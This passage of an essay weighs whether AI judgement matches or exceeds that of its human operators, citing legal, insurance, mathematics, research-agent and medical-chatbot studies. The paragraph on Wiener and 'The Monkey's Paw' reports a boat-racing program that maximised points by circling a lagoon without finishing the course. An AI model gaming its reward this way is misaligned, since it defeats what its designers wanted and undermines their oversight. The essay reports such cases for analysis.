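| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | 0 |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 8 | 60 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 | 2 |
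| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 | 10 |

On the landlord question, nearly every model answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues comment that the models treated a standard, which calls for judgement, as a fixed rule. In some places it nearly is one. Californian law presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable, so the models' answers may reflect the law rather than a judgement about what would be fair. The same could be true of detention. Patel and colleagues see the models' answer of 90 days as a sign that they favour the government, but American immigration law also sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. Whatever the cause, the gap between people's 10 days and the models' 90 is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' remark that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from people's.

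The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other groups. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the models' answers scored 0.702 when compared with men's and 0.695 when compared with women's.

The study's design probably exaggerates the contrast in spread. Patel and colleagues told the models to give a number without any reasoning, and all 26 models date from 2024 or 2025. A model that could reason first might take into account whether the landlord was fixing a burst pipe or repainting a wall. The people took under seven minutes on average for the whole survey, or about 16 seconds a question, so some of their disagreement may be due to haste.

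### The right outcome for the wrong reasons

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, sit an entrance exam in which they get a case and two hours to write a judgment. Most of the marks are for finding the right legal provisions and applying them to the facts, and few depend on which party wins. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam with the same time limit and a search system that supplied statutes and past rulings. The official committee marked the models' judgments, and so did another model, GPT-4o, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

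| Candidate | Committee's total (out of 100) | GPT-4o's total (out of 100) | Committee, legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three failed. Claude 4 Sonnet reached a largely correct outcome, but it cited articles that do not exist and confused procedural requirements with substantive ones. A study that compared only outcomes would have counted this as a success. The committee members said GPT-4.1's judgment looked like a real one until they read it carefully.

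GPT-4o's marks are more worrying than the failures, because it had the correct analysis and still gave nearly full marks for provisions that the committee thought worthless. It also ranked the candidates in a different order and placed them only five points apart, while the committee placed them 29 points apart. It came closest to the committee's marks on language and style. Marking a short factual answer against a reference, as in Han and colleagues' test, is evidently much easier than checking a legal argument against one. But Karp and colleagues used only one written case, and newer models have replaced all four that they tested.

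In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (PNAS, 2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared how language models and people judge the reliability of news websites. Six models gave ratings that largely matched those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that assess news sources. The researchers then had models and ordinary people choose criteria, look up content from the site and justify a rating. The two groups relied on different criteria. Loru and colleagues suggest that models rely on associations between words and reputations, and may mistake a reliable-sounding style for reliability. One of the researchers, Walter Quattrociocchi, argues that models do not evaluate what they write.

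This is weaker evidence than the Polish examination that models and people judge for different reasons. The models matched experts' ratings, but the researchers compared the models' criteria with those of non-experts, which would probably differ from experts' criteria too. A model could also match Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings by remembering them, since they are public. And the reasons that people and models give may not be their real ones.

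### When the wording changes

In 2024 an American appeals court considered whether a builder's insurance for "landscaping" covered a trampoline he had set into the ground. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park raises the same sort of question about the word "vehicle". American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand such a word, and one of them, Kevin Newsom, asked AI chatbots. He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from a vast range of writing.

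Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 imaginary insurance disputes, each of which about 30 people had already judged. They put each dispute to every model in nine wordings, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". A model that understood the dispute should reach the same verdict each time. Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute in the plainest wording, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts.

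Some of the wordings contain double negatives that would also confuse people. When Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome wordings, the models were still unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did better than the totals suggest, since at least eight of the nine wordings produced the same verdict in 68 of the 138 disputes. The people saw only one wording, so nobody knows how many of them would have answered differently if given another.

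GPT-4 was also closest to people's opinions. With the best wording, and a cut-off the researchers chose using people's answers, its output predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. In one dispute it got wrong, an artist fills a bath with paint to dip her sculptures in, the bath cracks, and paint runs down the walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did.

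Whether 83% is good enough depends on the alternative. Purushothama and colleagues think a judge should not rely on a tool that is wrong one time in six. They also discuss a study by Martínez, who tested GPT-4 on disputes from real cases and found similar figures. He concluded that models track ordinary people's views at least as well as courts do. If he is right, a judge who relies on her own sense of a word instead of a chatbot will not get closer to ordinary usage.

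GPT-4 came out in 2023, and most of the other models were small. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on similar disputes. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, rewording had relatively little effect on its answers, but they still did not match people's well. Consistency across wordings may therefore be easier to improve than agreement with people, though one follow-up is weak evidence for a trend.

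Irrelevant details can also affect a model's verdict in ways that are harder to notice than a change of wording. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the proposals from teams with and without AI about equally. GPT-4.1 came closer to the reviewers' scores than the other models did, but it ranked the proposals differently and gave higher scores to those from teams that had used AI. The topics may explain part of this preference, because the two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20. But the reviewers read the same proposals and did not favour the teams that had used AI. A university that used such a model to choose between applications might reward the use of AI.

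### The "Judge AI" experiment

One experiment gave a language model an appeal that real judges had decided in a 2016 study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and 31 American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide it. Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the case papers in two ways. They changed whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision, which is legally relevant, although the precedent was weak. They also changed whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which should not affect whether his conviction stands.

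Law professors expected the judges to follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. Instead, the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two portrayals of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, though a sample of only 31 judges could have missed a modest one. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character.

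When Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025), the model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, the opposite of the earlier result. They tried various instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist, a judge who decides by legal rules alone. Law students in the same experiment had also followed the precedent.

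The weak precedent did not settle the appeal, so someone had to decide how much it should count, and GPT-4o may have given it too much weight. But the judges responded to whether they liked the defendant, which is not good judgement, even if they may seem to fit Dreyfus's description of experts as the students fit his description of beginners. An expert shows good judgement by seeing past a weak precedent to a better legal argument, not by upholding the conviction of an unpleasant man when they would have freed a pleasant one on the same evidence.

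Both the judges and the model exercised judgement, in that they reached a verdict that no stated rule settled, but the model had better grounds. Weizenbaum's objection to the grounds on which computers decide applies more to the judges in this experiment. Mercy has a proper place in sentencing, and judges who rely on it should be able to say so in their reasons, even if someone could defend these judges by arguing that sympathy lets mercy into the law.

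In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so about half the time. Because the dispute had a correct answer, the experiment tests whether a judge follows the law more than how a judge decides when the law doesn't settle the case.

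### Noise or information

The judges' disagreement looks like a fault, but the disagreement over a landlord's notice may not be. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case against variation in their book *Noise* (2021). At an insurance company, they had underwriters set a price for the same risks independently. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, so what a customer paid depended heavily on who happened to handle the file. Kahneman and his co-authors call such unwanted variation noise, and they show that it adds to error just as bias does:

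average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right price is $100. A group of underwriters averages $100 with a standard deviation of $30, so their average squared error is 900, all of it from variance. A model averages $115 with a standard deviation of $5, so its average squared error is 250, with 225 from squared bias and 25 from variance. The model's price is usually closer, even though the model is biased and the underwriters as a group are not. On this view, consistency is one of the main reasons to use a machine.

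Others, including Arnal and colleagues, defend human graders by arguing that their disagreement carries information. They had the model DeepSeek V4-Pro grade the executives' problems, and its rankings agreed with an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings agreed with each other. The researchers call this an artefact, because the model exaggerated the differences between good and bad answers and missed the variety of expert opinion. But exaggerating differences does not change the order of a ranking. More likely, the model applied one standard consistently, which removed some of the experts' noise along with some of their real differences of opinion.

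Kahneman and his co-authors could accept much of this, since they object only to unwanted variation. The two sides disagree about which variation is unwanted, and asking the same person twice would help to settle that. If a doctor admits the man on Monday and sends an identical patient home on Friday, her inconsistency reveals nothing about his case. If she would admit him both times and her colleague would send him home both times, they may differ over how much risk is worth taking for an old man's wish to be at home. Replacing both doctors with a model that always admits would remove the inconsistency, but it would also settle the question of risk without anyone having argued about it. The formula for error can't resolve that question, because error can only be measured against a right answer. The same problem arises in deciding how long a government may detain an immigrant.

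Variation also makes second opinions useful. If two doctors each get 10% of cases wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong about only 1% of patients. If a model always gives the same answer, asking it twice catches no mistakes, and asking a different model may not catch many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their mistakes had fallen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched about 33% of the time. Doctors' mistakes are related too, since they read the same textbooks, but a hospital that replaces 20 doctors with one model loses whatever independence they had.

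A model's answer can reflect disagreement among people if its operator asks what share of them would say yes instead of asking for a verdict. In an early test of this approach, Brandon Waldon and colleagues, who wrote the insurance disputes, found that the model InstructGPT predicted more agreement than people showed. According to Purushothama and colleagues, its predictions improved when the request included a few examples of how people had answered.

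## Whether a machine can exceed its makers and users

A language model that judged better than people would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The ceiling claim, however, is that no machine can produce better results than its operator or maker could achieve or specify. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as specifying a result.

### What Lovelace wrote

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her English translation of an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea on the Analytical Engine, adding notes three times as long as the article. The last, Note G, sets out step by step how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many mathematical formulas. It also warns readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. Lovelace wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it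 to perform, and that it could follow an analysis but not anticipate any new truth.

Lovelace had a method for the Bernoulli numbers, so she could have ordered the engine to work out one that nobody had ever calculated. Even on her account, then, the engine could give its makers answers they didn't have, though only by a method someone had given it. Her table also contains a division with its two numbers reversed, so an engine that followed it would have produced a wrong result. She couldn't catch this by running the program because Babbage never built the engine.

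### Turing on surprise and on teaching a machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing discussed a version of Lovelace's objection which says that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He thought the objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. Someone who knows the rules of chess, for example, has in a sense all the information needed to find the best move in every position, but can still lose.

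Surprise is weak evidence of ability, though, since a broken calculator can also surprise its user. Turing's discussion of learning machines is a better reply to Lovelace. He suggested that researchers could program something like a child's mind, instead of an adult's, and then teach it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine. Such a machine could end up with a method that nobody had given it, which Lovelace had ruled out. Turing thought she could hardly have known better, since she had never seen a machine that learned.

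He also compared minds to piles of uranium. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance grows. He thought that most minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, and that a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to respond like those few, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

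### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later, the journal Science published an exchange on the same question. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought this made them dangerous as well as effective. One of his examples was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel replied in September that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

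This is surprising coming from Samuel, because his program had learned to play better than he did. It chose a move by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it found with a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not know the right weights, or even whether some features should count for or against a player. The program found the weights by playing against a copy of itself. One copy adjusted its weights during play to bring its score for a position closer to the score it reached by looking further ahead. If that copy won, the other took over its weights. In 1959 Samuel reported that 8 to 10 hours of play were enough for a program to become better at the game than its programmer.

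Samuel had put in the rules, the features, the aim of capturing pieces and the procedure for adjusting weights. He had not put in good play, except in the sense that axioms already contain every theorem that follows from them. So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is misleading about skill, though it is right about goals. The program played to win because Samuel had decided that it should, and no amount of practice would have changed that goal.

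Wiener could have agreed with that, because he mainly feared machines that pursue the goals people give them. He cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In 2016 OpenAI described a real case of the same kind. Its researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. Instead it circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the course. The program's goal came entirely from people, but they could not match its score and did not want what it was doing.

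Samuel's claim about intentions is weaker for machines that learn from examples, since the council's camera may have learned to detect number plates when the wardens meant it to detect vehicles. But a machine can pursue a goal equally well wherever the goal came from and whether or not anyone intended it. Wiener was right about skill, and Samuel was right that his program had no purpose of its own.

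### Self-play

Samuel still had to tell his program which features of a position might matter. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at the company DeepMind presented in 2017, did without this. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, starting with random moves. It has a neural network that takes a position and gives two outputs, a probability **p** for each legal move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

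1. Before each move, the program tries out 800 lines of play. It spends more of them on moves that the network favours and on moves that are going well.
2. The share of lines it spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than **p**, because they take into account what happened further on.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1.
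4. For every position in the game, a training procedure adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log p. The first part is small when the forecast was close to the result, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. (A further small term discourages extreme weights.)

The next games use a slightly better network, so the search gives better probabilities, which improve the network again. No person supplies a good move at any stage. Step 3 keeps the process from being circular, because the rules of chess determine who won, regardless of what the network predicted.

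After four hours of training on several thousand specialised processors, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, which was then one of the strongest chess programs and had a great deal of human chess knowledge built into it. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it did not win by calculating more. No human, including its makers, could play at that level.

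This refutes the ceiling claim if "specify" means giving the method. However, the makers did specify what counts as winning, and self-play requires a rule that scores every attempt automatically and the ability to make millions of attempts. Both are easy to arrange in chess, but a hospital has no such rule for discharges and cannot repeat the same patient's discharge many times.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

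Where no automatic rule exists, people have to supply the labels, and they may know less than the machine they are training. Researchers study this situation by having one model label examples for a stronger one, which they call weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Suppose a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model is 90% accurate after training on correct labels. If the strong model is 75% accurate after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. A strong model that only copied the weak model would stay at 60% and recover none of the gap.

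Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to let it keep confident answers that conflicted with the weaker model's labels. It recovered far less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. These models are old, but the result still contradicts the idea that a model can be no better than the one that supplies its training labels.

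The strong model has already learned a great deal from text before this training begins, so it needs the labels mainly to identify which task to do. The weak model's mistakes also do less harm if they are irregular, because there is no pattern in them to learn. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they copied for much the same reason. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, a strong model may copy them very accurately.

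In 2024 Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved a more exact version of this for tasks where the answer is a number. Under certain assumptions, the pupil's average squared error is lower than the teacher's by at least the average squared difference between their answers. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and that difference is 0.05, the pupil's error is at most 0.20. The main assumptions are that the pupil can represent the truth, and that training finds the best fit to the teacher's labels within a suitably well-behaved family of answers. Neither is certain to hold for a real language model.

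By 2026 researchers were also giving this problem to AI agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which several agents worked in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents did better than a human baseline of limited scope. The agents could do this because a program scored every attempt. But calculating C requires correct labels, so nobody can calculate the share recovered on the tasks where people would most like to know it, those where they do not know the right answers.

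### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof that they could not have found, which makes mathematics a good place to test the claim that a machine cannot exceed its makers and users. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom keeps in a catalogue. Some proved easy once anyone tried them, so an AI solving one can mean very little. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems in the catalogue that were still open. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and a person's solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, describes the resulting test.

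A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A separate checker, designed to withstand attempts to cheat, confirms that the submission proves exactly the original statement. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

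Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which do not count towards its score. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
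| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs in the table leave out the failures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at the other problems produced nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the test, points out that earlier demonstrations by AI companies were not systematic studies. Such demonstrations can leave out failures like these.

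By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so the total does not measure AI performance alone. OpenAI also produced its proofs outside the test's fixed budget, but that does not affect whether they are correct.

The requirement to use Lean probably makes models look weaker than they are. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

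Mathematicians had not solved these problems, although they, like the models, had learned from other mathematicians' work. The models' training on that work is therefore not a good defence of the ceiling claim. Bloom and Epoch AI stated each conjecture exactly and specified what would count as a proof, but they could not have specified the proofs themselves.

### Research papers without an answer key

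Much research has no equivalent of Lean for checking results. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 of model use, money for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

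The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised the research team. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

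The agents were not short of ideas, since they began with hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they gave up on these too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers read their drafts and raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but mixed the fatal ones with many minor ones. The agents had the relevant facts but failed to see which ones mattered. They treated the objections as about equally important and added caveats where a good researcher would have started again.

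The experiment is small, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the agents never recommended acceptance when reviewing their own drafts, although one outside AI tool did for early drafts. A further run on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better. The agents fell short of what their users could do, but the result doesn't imply that better agents must also fall short.

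Kirgis and colleagues suggest one way that machines might improve. The AI reviewers were better at finding faults than the agents were at avoiding them. If such reviews could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train agents, much as the rules of chess were used to train AlphaZero. Nobody knows yet whether they can, because both papers reviewed were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both.

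### Who discovered the enzyme?

In September 2026 a dispute arose in biology over how much of a discovery to credit to a machine. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA. One agent noticed a row of short, evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in some viruses that infect bacteria.

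Anthropic's scientists gave the first instructions and carried out all the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the scientists also supplied five example enzymes and have not published their exact instructions. The enzyme was not new. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a second protein beside them.

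Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had used Claude regularly for about the last three of those years and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the systems. He suspected that this material had gone into training later models, but said he could not be sure. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. The resemblance he describes is striking and extends to a reanalysis of the same 2022 experiment, but he allows that it could be a coincidence, and two groups that search public data for the same kind of enzyme may well reach similar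 results.

If he is right, Claude passed one user's discovery on to another. If Anthropic is right, Claude was only faster, finding in 21 hours what a specialist had needed much longer to work out. Either way, a person found it first, so the case is poor evidence that machines can exceed everyone who uses them. It does count against a narrower form of the ceiling claim, because the scientists who gave the instructions apparently did not know what the agents would find.

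One way to divide the credit is to remove each contribution in turn and see what is lost. Other scientists could give the same instructions to a model from another company that had never received Mestre's drafts. If it also found the repeats, his suspicion would be much weaker. The method fails when a discovery needs two contributors. Without the agents, Anthropic would have had no lead, and without the laboratory, it would have had no evidence that the repeats do anything, so each would get credit for the whole result.

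The same question came up in November, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles known from animal cells, in bacteria and viruses. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Another biologist, Edward Marcotte, was not surprised by the search results and thought the real advance was the laboratory work, which showed that the particles form. The question also arises in mathematics, where Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems, changed its policy in September for those that people and AI solve together.

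### Checking a result and recognising its worth

The claim that a machine is only as capable as its operator is false wherever the operator can check a result without being able to produce it, because the operator can then rely on a result that no one involved could have produced. Similarly, a person who cannot work out a padlock's combination can still tell when the lock opens. Proofs in Lean are the clearest case. Other cases are chess games and predictions that later events confirm.

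But a check covers only what someone designed it to cover. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving. Epoch AI relied on Bloom's taste for that, and called the selection highly subjective. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks that people are still better than machines at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. King led the team that built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them, so he has no obvious reason to play down what machines can do.

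When only human opinion can determine whether a result is good, people's abilities still limit the machine to some extent, but the limit is higher than the ceiling claim suggests. People can recognise good work that they could not have produced, as readers of novels do, and they can learn to recognise more. Sometimes a result can also be tested later in ways that were not possible at first. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic's enzyme system does, but if it turns out to edit genes, researchers will be able to see whether patients treated with it get better.

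A developer who trains a model on people's ratings of essays, legal arguments or research proposals risks discouraging answers that are better than the raters can recognise. A 2016 game of Go illustrates the problem. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, was playing Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. With the 37th move of their second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have, and some expert commentators took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo won, and players came to admire the move. Because Go has a final score, they had a reason to reconsider it. If AlphaGo had learned from the commentators' approval instead, its training would have discouraged the move.

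## How the operator's skill affects the result

The amplifier claim, that a machine's results improve with its operator's skill, may be true even if the machine can find proofs that no person could.

The idea goes back to two Americans who saw computers as partners for people when the machines were mostly used for arithmetic. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, published *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960. He had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. He proposed that people should set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, emphasized training more. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he treated a person's tools, language, methods and training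 as a single system, so a better tool would achieve little if its user never learned to work with it.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He thought the period before then might last 10 years or 500, though in chess it lasted only a few years.

### From choosing the task to using the answer

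A robot that repeats a surgeon's hand movements depends on her skill throughout an operation. A language model does more of the work by itself, but its operator still chooses and describes the task, supplies context, checks for errors and decides what to use. The doctor treating the man with the chest infection could do each of these well or badly.

She might ask a model which antibiotics are safe to take with his tablets, or whether he will cope alone tonight. A model can answer the first question from published information, but the second depends on facts that nobody has written down. Choosing suitable tasks may partly explain a large difference that Anthropic (2026) found for its Economic Index between conversations with its model Claude and single requests sent by software. It sampled a million conversations from November 2025 and a million requests from businesses' software. Claude estimated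 from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed for it. When software sent a single request and got a single reply, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In conversations it fell much more slowly, and the trend line reached 50% only at about 19 hours, which is an extrapolation. Anthropic suggests that people break long tasks into steps and correct the model as they go, but also that they avoid tasks they expect to fail. A skilled operator does both, and the figures do not separate the two effects.

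Stating the task matters because a model can correctly answer the wrong question. If a doctor asks whether a patient's score is below a guideline's cut-off when she already knows it is, a correct answer tells her nothing new. She is more likely to learn something by asking what could go wrong if the patient went home that night.

Context is harder to supply, because the operator has to know what is relevant before she can type it in. Doctors normally find this out by talking to the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients by Hampton and colleagues. In 66 cases, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for the doctors to reach the diagnosis they finally accepted. A patient who consults a chatbot has to work out much of what is relevant alone, unless the chatbot asks good questions.

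She has to check the model's answer. If it describes the man's kidneys as normal, she should notice that nobody has tested them. She may then use the advice on antibiotics and ignore the advice on discharge.

Small differences in skill at each point can add up to a large difference in the result. Suppose the machine never makes a mistake, but its operator has to get all five things right and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, the result is right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An operator who gets each one right 98% of the time gets the right result 90% of the time. Real operators can recover from some slips, for example by adding a forgotten fact when the model prompts for it, so the true loss is usually smaller.

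### The Oxford trial

A trial led from the University of Oxford measured how much of a chatbot's ability is lost when members of the public use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

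When the researchers gave the models the full stories directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without chatbots. On their own, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without chatbots.

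The transcripts show roughly where accuracy was lost. During the conversations, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, so about 26 percentage points had already been lost by that stage. At least another 34 were lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the person's final answer.

Missing context caused part of the early loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message contained only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. All the participants had the full story in front of them but didn't see which facts mattered. Real patients, who also have to notice their symptoms, might do worse. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot correctly sent one to emergency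 care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss came when people decided which suggestions to use. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions on people's final lists, 38.7% were correct, so people chose hardly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, so someone who copied everything the chatbot suggested would have scored about 69%, twice what people scored.

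People did no better with the chatbots than others did without them. But the models could do much better when they had all the details, so their ability did not limit the results. The final scores alone might mislead a reader into concluding that a machine is only as capable as its operator.

Doctors seem to lose much less. In the American trial with written cases, physicians who consulted an AI system did about as well as the system alone. This suggests that medical knowledge helps people use a medical chatbot, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different cases and scoring. The Oxford participants also had little at stake, since they weren't actually ill.

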